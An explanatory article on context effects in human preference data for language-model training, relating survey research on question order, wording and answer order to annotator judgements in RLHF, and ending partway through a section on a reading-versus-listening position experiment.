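# Context effects in human preference data: what survey methodology shows about their size and their remedies

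## How preference data are collected and what a context effect is

Preference data are records of human judgements about the output of language models. A person reads a prompt and two or more responses, picks the best response or scores each one, and moves on to the next prompt. Developers collect thousands of these judgements, train a second model to predict them, and use its predictions to adjust the language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it has been a standard part of building chat assistants since about 2022.

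Survey methodologists have known for decades that an answer can change with the preceding question, the wording, or the order of the answer options. Such a change is called a context effect when it comes from what surrounds the thing being judged rather than from the thing itself. Preference data also consist of answers to questions, so they could contain context effects too. If they do, a model may learn from the screen layout or the order in which people saw the items, as well as from what they think of its responses.

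### From prompt to reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the oldest and best-documented preference datasets, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as annotators, the people who judge the material. It collected about 33,000 prompts, roughly four in five from customers and the rest from the annotators, and had its models write four to nine responses to each.

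An annotator first saw the responses one at a time, gave each an overall rating from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it followed the instruction or contained violent content. The annotator then ranked the whole set from best to worst, with ties allowed. Because annotators had already scored every response, the ranking was hardly a fresh judgement. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons (judgements of which of two responses to the same prompt is better), and a ranking of nine contains 36.

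The team dropped the ties and trained a reward model on the remaining comparisons. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number, which is higher for responses that annotators would probably prefer. In the last stage, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

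The annotators who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of the annotators whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other annotators with 69.6%. Taste, carelessness and context could all contribute to the disagreement between annotators, but an agreement rate doesn't show how much each contributes.

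Practice has since become more varied, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. The open Tülu 3 recipe used about a million preference pairs, followed by a round of training on tasks with checkable answers. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 rely much more on checkable tasks and use preference-trained reward models near the end of training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, notes that labels can come from annotators, expert raters, AI feedback or automatic verifiers. Nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models.

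When people do the judging today, they usually compare two responses on a graded scale. Lambert describes two common versions, a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Developers who used the eight-point scale still reduced the answers to A or B before training. Others collect ratings, which are scores for single responses, and then pair a high-scoring response with a lower-scoring one. In every format, the "chosen" response is only better than the one it was paired with, and both may be wrong.

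Lambert calls interface design more an art than a science because researchers have hardly studied how small changes to the interface affect what people do. Outsiders also have little to study, since as of 2026 no one has released an open model with fully open human preference data and a description of the methods used to collect them.

### The Bradley-Terry model and what it leaves out

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, in which every response has a score s and the chance that an annotator chooses A over B depends on the difference:

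P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training infers the scores from the annotators' choices. For each comparison, the reward model's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B, so choices to which the model gave a low probability change the scores most.

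Comparisons depend only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change that difference, so the comparisons can't be used to determine whether a score of 2 on one prompt is equivalent to a score of 2 on another.

The model allows for inconsistent choices. When two responses' scores differ by one point, it predicts that annotators will pick the weaker one 27% of the time. But the score depends only on the prompt and the response, and the formula has no term for the side of the screen, the previous item or the phrasing of the question. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the model obeys Luce's axiom of choice, under which the odds between two options don't depend on what other options are present. They doubt that people are rational enough to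 satisfy this axiom. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the formula as "a local approximation to a complex feedback process", which seems about right.

Suppose the annotators in this example also favour whichever response they read first, by 0.4 points. With A first, the gap grows to 1.4 and annotators choose A 80% of the time. With B first, it shrinks to 0.6 and they choose A 65% of the time. If A happened to come first for every annotator, the reward model would learn a gap of 1.4, because its input contains the text of the responses but not the order in which they were shown.

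Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, and in the example A stays ahead whichever response comes first. On this view, context effects do harm when responses are nearly equal. If A had led by only 0.3 points, showing B first every time would have reversed the order. However, the usual training objective weighs the size of the reward against the penalty for drift, so an inflated gap can still push a model further than the annotators' opinions would justify.

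### How a person arrives at an answer

The standard account of how context affects survey answers comes from Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988). *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* describes answering an attitude question as four steps. The respondent works out what the question is about (comprehension), recalls relevant beliefs and feelings (retrieval), combines them into an opinion (judgement), and fits that opinion to one of the available answers (mapping). Earlier questions can interfere with each step.

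How people retrieve their beliefs from memory explains much of why context effects occur. When people answer a question, they draw on only some of what they believe about the subject, favouring whatever is easiest to recall at that moment, including things an earlier question has just brought to mind. A person with stable views can therefore answer the same question differently depending on what came before it.

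An annotator might see the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue" with two responses. Response A is three plain, correct sentences. Response B is longer, includes a charming comparison with bouncing balls, and gets one fact about light wrong. The annotator's task is to say which response is better.

The first step is comprehension. The annotator must decide whether "better" means better for the child or better as physics. The instructions may settle it. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness first when labeling InstructGPT's training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same annotator could reasonably choose B under the first rule and A under the second.

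The annotator then has to recall relevant knowledge, such as half-remembered school physics and a sense of what ten-year-olds can follow. Most of the material is on the screen, so retrieval is partly reading, and an annotator who skims B will miss the mistake. An annotator whose previous judgment depended on a factual error is more likely to look for one.

In the judgement step, the annotator weighs the mistake against the charm and needs some standard for both. B may look brilliant after ten dull responses in a row. In the last step, mapping, the annotator has to turn a faint preference for A into either "A better" or a tie, and an eight-point scale has no tie. An annotator who gave B a 6 and A a 5 on an earlier screen is also under some pressure to rank B above A for consistency, whatever a second reading suggests.

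These steps take effort, and people often put in less than they require. Survey researchers use "satisficing" to mean giving an acceptable answer with little effort instead of a considered one. In the milder form, the person goes through the steps carelessly, for instance by reading only the first lines of each response. In the extreme form, the person skips retrieval and judgement and always picks the response on the left. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, found the four-step model still productive after three decades, but saw satisficing as a useful supplement because the original model had neglected motivation.

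Satisficing also makes people easier to sway. Tourangeau and Rasinski noted from studies of persuasion that respondents who care little about an issue may retrieve almost nothing about it from memory and rely on cues in the immediate situation. An annotator judging answers to a stranger's question about tax law near the end of a long shift is in a similar position.

### The kinds of context effect

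Context can move a judgement in two directions. Assimilation moves it towards the surrounding material, and contrast moves it away. Suppose an annotator would rate a middling response 4 out of 7 by itself, but reads it straight after a superb one. If the superb response raises the rating to 5, that is assimilation, and if it lowers the rating to 3, that is contrast.

The direction of a context effect can't be predicted from the definitions alone. Tourangeau and Rasinski, who preferred the terms "carryover" and "backfire", conceded that context effects are hard to predict and sometimes hard to replicate, because several processes produce them and may work against each other. An experiment that finds no average shift therefore doesn't show that context was harmless, since some annotators' ratings may have moved up and others' down.

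Other names refer to the cause of the shift. A position effect is a change in choices or ratings caused by the order of the two responses in a pair or the side on which each appears. For example, there is a position effect if response A beats response B in 60 of 100 comparisons when A is on the left and in 50 of 100 when A is on the right, and chance can be ruled out as the explanation.

A sequence effect is a change in judgment caused by the items judged earlier in the same session. After a string of responses with invented references, an annotator may give an honest but vague one a 6 that it would not have received at the start of the day. Kaufmann and colleagues list causes other than comparison with earlier items: people learn how the task works, their preferences develop as they go, and their effort rises and falls.

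A framing effect is a change in answers caused by rewording a question without changing its substance. With two responses and no ties, "which is better?" and "which is worse?" should produce opposite answers unless there is a framing effect. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) includes a very small, related test in which 15 participants rated the harm in two pairs of equivalent prompts on a scale from 1 to 100. Rewording shifted the average score by 17.7 points across the two pairs, but the shift was statistically significant for only one of them. The paper also reports that about 13% of participants moved by 15 points or more, which is hard to reconcile with so large an average shift. The test at most illustrates the idea, and it measured harm ratings rather than choices between responses.

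A shift in people's answers counts as a context effect only if the change that caused it leaves the substance of the question the same. When OpenAI's annotators switched from putting helpfulness first to putting truthfulness first, they were answering a different question, so any change in their choices was appropriate and not a context effect. People often disagree about whether a result is a framing effect because they disagree about whether two wordings mean the same thing.

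Kaufmann and colleagues cite psychological research according to which people often construct their preferences while being asked about them, so there may be no settled judgement for context to shift. Context effects are also not always mistakes. Tourangeau and Rasinski observed that an earlier question sometimes makes people apply a norm whose relevance they had not noticed, and that the change can last. For example, an annotator who discovers a fabricated reference in item 12 and checks references from then on is doing the job better because of context.

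Researchers can measure a context effect without settling this. If they randomly assign annotators to different arrangements, the difference between the groups' answers is the context effect, whether or not either group's answers can be called true. Deciding which arrangement to trust is a separate question.

### How far labelling resembles a survey

In *Position*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) make the fullest case for applying survey knowledge to data labelling. They note that a labelling screen looks much like a web survey, with a question and a closed set of answers. The question may be factual (is there a bicycle in this photo?) or a matter of opinion (which of these responses is more helpful?). Both labelling and surveys need answers that capture people's real judgements and respondents who represent the views that matter.

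Their argument applies most strongly to opinion questions, and feedback on model responses is mostly opinion. Survey respondents often have no finished opinion to report, so they form one on the spot, influenced by the question, the answer options, the look of the page and whatever came before. They also tend to skip instructions and rarely open definitions hidden behind a link. The InstructGPT screen hid extra information in the same way.

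Eckman and colleagues offer much of this as hypotheses, along with a list of remedies. The labelling experiments they cite are mostly about hate speech and offensive language, so we need separate evidence on whether people choosing between two chatbot answers behave the same way. Three differences between surveys and labelling affect which findings are likely to carry over.

The first is repetition. A survey asks a fixed set of many different questions, whereas an annotator answers the same question about one item after another, often until he or she decides to stop. A questionnaire designer who worries that one question will affect answers to another can move them apart, but in a labelling queue every item follows another of the same kind. Annotators can readily compare each item with the one before, and even a slight influence has thousands of chances to affect their judgements. One advantage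 of repetition is that each annotator can receive a different random order, because a queue of unrelated prompts has no natural flow to preserve.

Labelling also differs from surveys in what people judge. Survey respondents mostly answer questions about themselves, while annotators mostly judge something outside themselves. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) formalises this difference. In the classical survey model, a recorded answer equals the person's true value plus error. For example, someone who watches three hours of television a day might report two on one occasion and four on another. In labelling, the true value belongs to the item, and the paper splits the error into the item's difficulty, the annotator's stable habits, and situational noise such as tiredness or distraction.

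Context effects don't fit neatly into that scheme. A shift that varies from one session to the next acts like situational noise, and averaging over several annotators will shrink it. But if every annotator saw the same response on the left, or the same excellent answer just before, their judgments all shifted the same way. That shift looks like a property of the item, and adding more annotators won't reveal it.

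Preference judgements fall between the two models, since they concern an outside object but ask for something like a personal opinion. Chew and colleagues allow for this with a version in which each annotator has their own true label. For context effects, this probably means that survey findings about faulty memory carry over less well than findings about standards of comparison, because annotators can reread the responses on the screen.

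The last difference is purpose. A survey estimates a share of a population, such as the proportion of adults without health insurance, so if question order moves the answers by five points, the published figure is off by five points. Preference data are used to train a reward model to score responses no person has judged, not to publish the share of annotators who preferred A on a particular prompt. A shift unrelated to the responses' content therefore mainly adds noise to what the reward model learns. A shift that correlates with some feature of the text is worse. If the software always put the newer model's responses on the right, and annotators tended to choose the response on the right, the reward model would learn to favour whatever distinguishes the newer model's style.

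Ordinary datasets are poorly suited to revealing context effects. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) note in their course slides, *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, that large labelling projects typically gather about three labels on each of thousands of items, whereas a survey asks its whole sample far fewer questions. Three labels are too few to show whether a given response fared better on the left than on the right. To detect that, researchers need to either pool many items whose responses were shown in random order or run an experiment that deliberately varies the order.

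## What survey experiments found about question order, wording and answer order

Survey researchers have deliberately varied questionnaires since the 1940s. Their basic tool is the split ballot, in which randomly chosen groups answer different versions.

Polls without random assignment are much harder to interpret. In CBS polls, the share of respondents with a favourable opinion of Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, rose from 20% in January 1995 to 40% a month later. CBS News attributed the rise to question order, because the January question followed several about Bill Clinton and the February one followed a question about Pat Buchanan, a more hard-line Republican. That may be right, but news during the month between the polls could also have changed opinions.

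### Reporters, unions and even-handedness

In the most famous split ballot on question order, from 1948, 37% of one group of Americans said that the United States should let Communist reporters in to send news back to their own countries. The share was 73% in the other group, which had first been asked whether a Communist country like Russia should admit American reporters. Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley published these results in 1950.

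Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found a much smaller effect, as Stark, Silber and colleagues recount in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (2018). *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014) reports that 55% accepted Communist reporters when asked about them first, and 75% did when asked about American reporters first. On those numbers, the effect shrank because more people accepted Communist reporters without the prompt, while those asked about American reporters first answered much as in 1948.

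The usual explanation is fairness, which survey researchers call the norm of even-handedness. Someone who has just said that Russia should admit American reporters finds it awkward to refuse Russian reporters the same right. Stark and colleagues set out three conditions under which the norm should change answers. People must accept it in principle, they must favour one side when they think about each side alone, and the norm must come to mind only at the second question, since a person who thought of it earlier would apply it to both answers.

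In the United States and nine other countries, Stark and colleagues repeated a question-order experiment that Gallup first ran in 1947. Respondents answered one question about whether labour unions should be free to spend money on election campaigns and another about whether businesses should. In 1947, support for union spending was 23% when that question came first and 16% when it followed the one about businesses. Support for business spending was 14% when that question came first and 24% when it followed the one about unions. In the American repeat in 2014, the shifts were between five and six points.

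Abroad, the effect appeared in five of the six countries where respondents favoured one side over the other, and in none of the four samples where they treated unions and businesses alike. This is good evidence that the effect depends on respondents liking one of the two things more than the other. Education made no consistent difference, which counts against the idea that educated people would show a smaller effect because they think of fairness unprompted.

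### Two pairs of politicians

A norm of equal treatment can only bring two answers closer together, so it can't explain why answers sometimes move apart. David Moore, then at Gallup, published four split ballots in 2002 that gave four different patterns. In each, half the sample heard question A and then B, and the other half heard B and then A. The percentages in the table come from *Are Quantum Models for Order Effects Quantum?* (Moreira and Wichert, 2017), and each poll included just over 1,000 people.

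| Gallup poll | Opinion | When the question came first | When it came second |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1997 | Bill Clinton is honest and trustworthy | 50% | 57% |
| September 1997 | Al Gore is honest and trustworthy | 68% | 60% |
| March 1995 | Newt Gingrich is honest and trustworthy | 41% | 33% |
| March 1995 | Bob Dole is honest and trustworthy | 60% | 64% |
| June 1996 | Many or almost all white people dislike black people | 41% | 53% |
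| June 1996 | Many or almost all black people dislike white people | 46% | 56% |
| July 1999 | Pete Rose should be eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame | 64% | 52% |
| July 1999 | Shoeless Joe Jackson should be eligible | 45% | 33% |

Clinton's figure rose when he followed Gore and Gore's fell when he followed Clinton, so the gap between them shrank from 18 points to 3, which is an assimilation effect. Gingrich and Dole show a contrast effect, since their figures moved apart and the gap grew from 19 points to 31. Both polls asked the same question, and each paired two leading politicians from one party, so a pollster could not have predicted the direction of the effect from the design.

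In the other two polls, both answers moved in the same direction, which neither term describes. The baseball poll also changed more than just the question order, because the interviewer reminded people of the gambling charges against each player before asking about him. Anyone answering the second question had therefore just heard about two scandals.

These shifts are large for a poll, but events can move opinion further. On 3 October 1997, less than a month after the Clinton and Gore experiment, Gallup found that only 47% considered Gore honest, according to *Conditions for Quantum Interference in Cognitive Sciences* (2013). The comparison is rough because the surrounding questions may have differed too.

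### The inclusion/exclusion model

In 1992, Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless proposed an account that allows for effects in both directions. To judge something, a person needs an impression of it (the target) and a standard to compare it with. People form both on the spot, partly from what an earlier question has brought to mind. The direction of the effect depends on whether they use that information in their impression of the target or in the standard.

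If information that comes to mind seems to belong to the target being judged, it becomes part of the impression of the target and pulls the judgement towards itself, which is called assimilation. If it seems to belong to something else, it can become part of the standard the target is compared with. The target then looks worse against a good standard and better against a bad one, which is called contrast.

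Schwarz and Bless tested this by having some people think about politicians caught up in a scandal. These people rated politicians in general as less trustworthy than other participants did, but rated specific other politicians as more trustworthy. The ratings moved in opposite directions because the disgraced politicians are included in "politicians in general" but are different people from the specific politicians being rated.

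Assimilation of this kind also occurs in ordinary polls. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* cites a December 2008 poll in which 88% of Americans who had just rated President Bush were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 78% of those who hadn't. The president's performance is part of how things are going, so people had reason to include it in their answer about the country.

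Strack, Martin and Schwarz reported a similar result in 1988, which became a textbook case. People's answers about how happy they were with their dating and with life in general were correlated when the dating question came first, but not when the general question did. Later studies have had mixed success in reproducing this, so the result is more useful for illustrating the mechanism than for estimating the size of the effect.

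The model is verbal, but some simple arithmetic shows what it implies for a very good or very bad neighbouring item. Let t be the value of the target by itself, s the usual standard, and e the value of the neighbour, and suppose the judgement depends on t − s. If the neighbour makes up a fraction w of the impression of the target, and a fraction v of the standard, then

shift in the judgement = w(e − t) − v(e − s)

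For example, an annotator might rate a middling response, worth 4 on a 7-point scale, against a standard of 4, just after reading a superb response worth 7. If the superb response enters the annotator's impression of the middling one with a weight of 0.2, the rating rises by 0.6. If it enters the standard with the same weight instead, the rating falls by 0.6. Both shifts reverse if the earlier response was a terrible one worth 1. If the earlier response enters both the impression and the standard with equal weight, the shifts cancel out.

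In this formula, an extreme neighbour has a larger effect in either direction and is less likely to seem part of the target. Herr, Sherman and Fazio found in 1983 that moderate examples tended to produce assimilation, while extreme ones were more likely to produce contrast. So as the neighbour gets better, the target's rating should first rise a little and later drop.

The effect also depends on how broad the target is. A broad target such as "politicians in general" can include almost any example, while a specific one can include few. A chatbot's response to one prompt is about as specific as a target can be, so the model suggests that annotators will mostly use the previous item as a standard of comparison, making contrast more common than assimilation. Assimilation is more plausible if the annotator thinks both responses came from the same system.

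In a 1987 study by Wedell, Parducci and Geiselman, people rated a photograph of an unattractive face lower after seeing an attractive one, but higher when the two were shown side by side. The attractive face's rating stayed the same. Findings about items judged in sequence may therefore not hold for two responses on the same screen.

The model's main weakness is that it doesn't predict where people will put the information. After seeing the results, one can say that respondents thought of Clinton and Gore as a team and of Gingrich and Dole as individuals, but this only redescribes the percentages unless someone separately measures how respondents thought of them.

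### Conversational rules and sampled considerations

Another explanation is that people don't normally ask the same thing twice in conversation, so respondents may assume that a second question is about something the first one left out. Schuman and Presser's 1979 abortion experiment is the standard example. When Americans were first asked whether a married woman who wanted no more children should be able to get a legal abortion, 60.7% said yes. When that question followed one about abortion when the baby is likely to have a serious defect, 48.1% said yes. Support in the case of a defect was about the same in either order.

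On the conversational account, people who have just answered the question about a birth defect assume that the married woman has other reasons, and fewer of them find those reasons convincing. But when Bishop, Oldendick and Tuchfarber asked people to explain their answers about the married woman, nobody mentioned birth defects. The main alternative explanation is perceptual contrast. Just as a medium weight feels light after a heavy one, wanting no more children may seem a weak reason after a very strong one.

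Conversational subtraction and contrast both depend on people seeing a defect as the stronger reason. Stark and colleagues found the effect in 10 of the 11 samples where people saw it that way, all but Japan. But they also found it in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, where support was equally high for both reasons, and neither explanation easily accounts for that. In Norway the drop was 10.7 points.

John Zaller and Stanley Feldman offered a more general explanation in 1992. They argued that most people have considerations both for and against any policy, and that a person's answer is roughly the average of the considerations in mind at the time. On this account, an earlier question affects the answer by changing which considerations come to mind.

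An example shows why this should affect ambivalent people most. Suppose someone holds five considerations in favour of a policy and five against, recalls three at random, and goes with the majority. That person says yes half the time. If an earlier question has already brought one favourable consideration to mind, only one of the other two needs to be favourable, and the chance of a yes rises to 72%. Someone with nine considerations in favour and one against says yes every time, whichever consideration the earlier question brought to mind.

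This account does not easily explain contrast, because a question about Dole would have to remind people of unflattering things about Gingrich. Sampling, conversation, fairness and comparison probably all operate in real surveys, and a percentage shift by itself rarely shows which one caused it.

### A regularity in pairs of answers

None of these accounts predicts an exact number. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) derives one from a model that uses the mathematics of quantum theory. The model represents a person's beliefs as an arrow and each possible answer as a direction. The closer the arrow lies to an answer's direction, the more likely the person is to give that answer, and giving it turns the arrow to point that way. The order of the questions matters because answering the first changes the person's state of mind before the second.

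Write p(AyBn) for the share of people who say yes to A and then no to B, p(ByAn) for the share who say yes to B and then no to A, and so on. Let the shift for a question be the share who say yes when it comes second minus the share who say yes when it comes first. In the model, the shifts for A and B are

shift for A = 2p(ByAy) − 2θ√(p(Ay)p(By))

shift for B = 2p(AyBy) − 2θ√(p(Ay)p(By))

Here p(Ay) and p(By) are the shares who say yes when each question comes first, and θ measures how similar the two yes answers are. The last term is identical in both lines, so it disappears when one subtracts the second line from the first. Writing out the two shifts in terms of the four possible pairs of answers then gives what the authors call the QQ equality:

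p(AyBn) + p(AnBy) = p(ByAn) + p(BnAy)

The share of people who answer yes to one question and no to the other should be the same in both orders. Among people who gave a definite answer about both Clinton and Gore, it was 22.1% with Clinton first and 22.5% with Gore first. For Gingrich and Dole, it was 40.3% and 40.6%. In the baseball poll, it was 34% in one order and 19% in the other. Wang and Busemeyer attribute this failure to the reminders about gambling, which violate their derivation's assumption that only the order changes.

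*Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* (Wang, Solloway and colleagues, 2014) extended the test to 70 national surveys, 66 from the Pew Research Center and four from Gallup, each with 651 to 3,006 people. Inside Science reported that the equality held whenever the two questions were asked back to back.

The evidence is less varied than the number of surveys suggests. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (2015) shows that 26 of the surveys used the same pair of questions, on approval of the president and satisfaction with the country, and another 15 asked about Republican and Democratic leaders in Congress. "Held" means only that the difference was too small to be statistically significant. In one of Wang and Busemeyer's own laboratory experiments, with just over 100 people in each group, the two shares differed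 by 7.6 percentage points and the result still counted as having held.

Other researchers dispute the quantum interpretation. Moreira and Wichert show that a classical model with the same geometry gives the same results, and *Conditions for Quantum Interference in Cognitive Sciences* argues that the equality needs no quantum explanation. Putting Gore first raised the share who trusted both men from 49% to 56% and cut the share who trusted neither from 29% to 21%, but the share who trusted only one hardly changed. The equality is useful whichever interpretation is right, because if it clearly fails in a split ballot, researchers have reason to check whether something besides the order differed between the groups.

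### Changes in wording

In the classic wording experiment, which Donald Rugg reported in 1941, more Americans would "not allow" public speeches against democracy than would "forbid" them. Either policy stops the speeches, so the difference is a framing effect in the strict sense. "Forbid" seems to sound harsher, and some people who are willing to withhold permission are reluctant to impose a ban.

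Other changes in form can change answers just as much. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes an experiment in which Schuman and Presser gave people one of two opposite statements. Of those given the statement that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, 59.6% agreed. Of those given the reverse, 43.2% disagreed. The two figures should have been the same, but some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given.

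Offering a list of answers also changes the answers people give. When Schuman and Presser asked what people most wanted in a job, 59.1% picked important work with a feeling of accomplishment from a list of five options. Without a list, 21.3% named something comparable. Chances of advancement drew 17.2% with the list and 1.8% without it.

Many people choose a middle option when a question explicitly offers one. Offering it raised the share of neutral answers by 10 to 20 percentage points in one series of experiments and by 15 to 49 in another. In the first series, the people who moved to the middle came proportionately from both sides, so the balance of opinion stayed the same. In the second, the balance changed in two of the three experiments that could test this. Adding a tie option to a preference scale may therefore change which response is ahead, as well as how many annotators express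 a preference.

The way a question is asked can change even factual answers. In 1976, Locander and Burton tested ways of asking about family income over the telephone. One version started by asking whether income was more than $5,000 and raised the amount until the person said no, which put 37.5% of respondents at $15,000 or more. Another started at $25,000 and lowered the amount until the person said yes, which put 63.7% at $15,000 or more. Most people have at least a fair idea of their income, so a lack of opinions can't explain the 26-point difference.

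Kalton and Schuman found that adding a token alternative to a question, as in "do you favour or oppose X?", usually has little effect on the answers, but naming a real alternative, as in "do you favour X or Y?", often has a large effect. In a number of the experiments with real alternatives, the alternative may have raised a new issue, so the difference may not be entirely a framing effect.

### The order of the answers

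The best evidence on answer order comes from telephone surveys. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) analysed 548 experiments from Gallup surveys between 1995 and 2000. In each, interviewers read two answers in one order to about half the sample and in the reverse order to the rest. On average, an answer gained 2.19 percentage points when it was read second.

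Most of the individual experiments showed no clear effect. The last answer had a statistically significant advantage in 19.2% of them, and the first answer had one in 1.8%, which is no more than chance would produce. The proposed explanation is that a listener has no time to think about the first answer before hearing the second, which is then the freshest in memory. People who are satisficing consider that answer, find it acceptable, and stop.

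The differences between questions fit this explanation. The advantage of coming last was larger for questions that were hard to follow, and about two points larger when the answers were complete sentences rather than single words. It averaged 2.9 points among people who hadn't finished high school and 0.6 points among people with at least some college education. It was also larger for questions with wording that signaled people should wait for the options, such as "which of the following", than for questions people could start answering at once.

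Each earlier question also added about 0.03 points, or roughly 1.5 points over 50 questions. This trend did not appear among questions with 20 or fewer before them, so respondents seem to tire only in fairly long interviews.

The direction appears to reverse when people read the options. In the studies that Kalton and Schuman reviewed, people who saw the options in writing slightly favoured the first one. With spoken options the older results were mixed, and in four experiments with simple questions the effect, if there was one, was an advantage of about two points for the first option. Annotators read the responses they compare, so the telephone results give little reason to expect them to favour the second response. Those results do suggest that any position effect will be larger when the material is long and difficult.

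### How typical the famous cases are

Researchers usually publish order experiments on questions they expected to interact, so the textbook percentages are a poor guide to the average question. Smith (1988), in *Context Effects in the General Social Survey*, looked for effects without choosing the questions first. In 1988 this long-running American survey began giving random thirds of its sample different selections of questions, so the same question could follow different material in different groups.

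Smith compared about 500 variables in 1988 and 442 in 1989, many of them the same. He checked the significant differences against the other year and earlier surveys, looked for a plausible cause, and judged that 11 or 12 were real context effects, with an average size of 7.5 points. Schuman and Presser had earlier checked 113 attitude questions in a Detroit survey and found eight significant differences, about three of which looked real. Together, the two studies suggest that unplanned context effects occur in about one in 40 to 60 questions.

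That count leaves out small effects. Each group had about 500 people, so on a yes-or-no question that split opinion evenly, a difference in a single year had to reach seven or eight points to pass Smith's test. The test would almost always have missed a two-point shift like the average in the telephone experiments. The average of 7.5 points therefore covers only effects large enough to detect, and selecting them by significance probably exaggerates their size.

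Smith also warned that the survey kept sets of related questions together in a fixed order, so it could not detect effects within those sets, where he thought they were most likely. Kalton and Schuman are more cautious, because many experiments with closely related questions have found no order effect. An annotator's queue is more like one of these sets than a whole questionnaire, so the figure of one in 40 to 60 is weak evidence of how often context affects annotation.

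The questions that context did affect had some features in common. Many were very broad. For example, agreement that most people can be trusted was 11 points lower after questions about crime. Respondents can't review a lifetime of dealings with other people in a few seconds, so they rely heavily on recent thoughts. Questions with vague terms were also easier to influence, such as those about a "church", which could mean a congregation or a whole denomination. Questions about simple facts, such as the respondent's age, showed no effects, and Smith argued that people who already had an answer would resist context even on a broad subject. He developed this explanation after seeing which questions were affected, so it is a reasonable hypothesis more than a tested rule.

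In one of his examples, an earlier question changed what went into a later answer, and the effect depended on how people had answered the earlier question. When people had just reported on their own finances, 30% of those who were better off had a great deal of confidence in banks, compared with 20% of those who were worse off. When they hadn't, the figures were 18% and 21%.

"Which response is better?" is also broad and vague, although annotators rely less on memory to answer it.

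When a change in question order or wording shifts people's answers, comparisons between groups often stay much the same. Across the countries that Stark and colleagues studied, the percentages in one question order correlated with those in the other at between 0.91 and 0.99, so the countries' relative positions were almost the same whichever question came first. Schuman and Presser had proposed this as a general pattern, and survey analysts often rely on it when they compare groups instead of reporting raw percentages. But the pattern doesn't always hold. In Schuman and Presser's question about jobs, men were more likely than women to choose pay and advancement from the list, but the difference vanished when people answered in their own words.

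## Experiments on which of two responses is shown first

People slightly favour the first option when they read a list and the last when they hear one. An annotator comparing two chatbot responses reads them, but the responses are often so long that, like a listener, the annotator has partly forgotten the first by the end of the second. We therefore can't predict even the direction of the effect from survey results.

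### Reading and listening to the same responses

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) reports the most informative experiment. The researchers used two responses from each of 100 conversations in PRISM, a public dataset in which people rated chatbot responses to their own messages. A speech program read all 200 responses aloud in one voice. The researchers recruited 106 people in the United States and randomly assigned half to read the responses and half to listen to them. They dropped 12 people who failed an attention check, which left 48 readers and 46 listeners.

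Almost all participants judged 20 pairs. For each pair, they saw the conversation so far and then the two responses, one after the other. They rated each response from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the number, then chose A, B or a tie. The researchers counterbalanced the order, so a response's position was unrelated to its quality. Eight to ten people rated each response.

The paper reports that listeners rated a response about 2.6 points lower when it was presented first (coefficient −2.61, 95% confidence interval −4.65 to −0.58). Listeners are the model's baseline, and a separate model of listeners alone gives almost the same figure. For readers, the model adds a further −0.51, which makes the drop about 3.1 points. The interval for that extra term runs from −3.42 to 2.40, so it is unclear whether order matters more in text or in speech.

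The researchers later tested five new groups of 15 to 23 listeners on 30 prompts each, using different voices or also reading the earlier conversation aloud. The groups were too small to establish the size of the effect, but four of them rated the second response higher, by 1.2 to 3.3 points. The fifth rated the first response higher by 1.6 points.

The effect that Broukhim and colleagues call strong looks small beside the rest of their data. When readers declared a winner, their ratings of the two responses differed by 41.7 points on average, with a median of 34. Being shown first lowered a response's rating by 3.1 points, about 7% of that average. They call 41.7 a "decision threshold", but it is an average, and readers declared many winners on much smaller gaps. When readers called a tie, their two ratings differed by 3.3 points on average, which is about the size of the order effect.

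Ratings did not drift over the 20 trials, even though participants worked faster as they went. The estimated change was 0.03 points per standard deviation of trial number, with an interval from −1.02 to 1.07. This rules out a large general rise or fall, but not an influence of each pair on the next.

### Text and speech as a mode effect

Survey researchers call it a mode effect when people answer differently by telephone, on paper or on a screen. Broukhim and colleagues seem to have found a very large one. When they compared average ratings, readers and listeners agreed on the better response for only 53 of the 100 prompts, where chance would have produced about 50.

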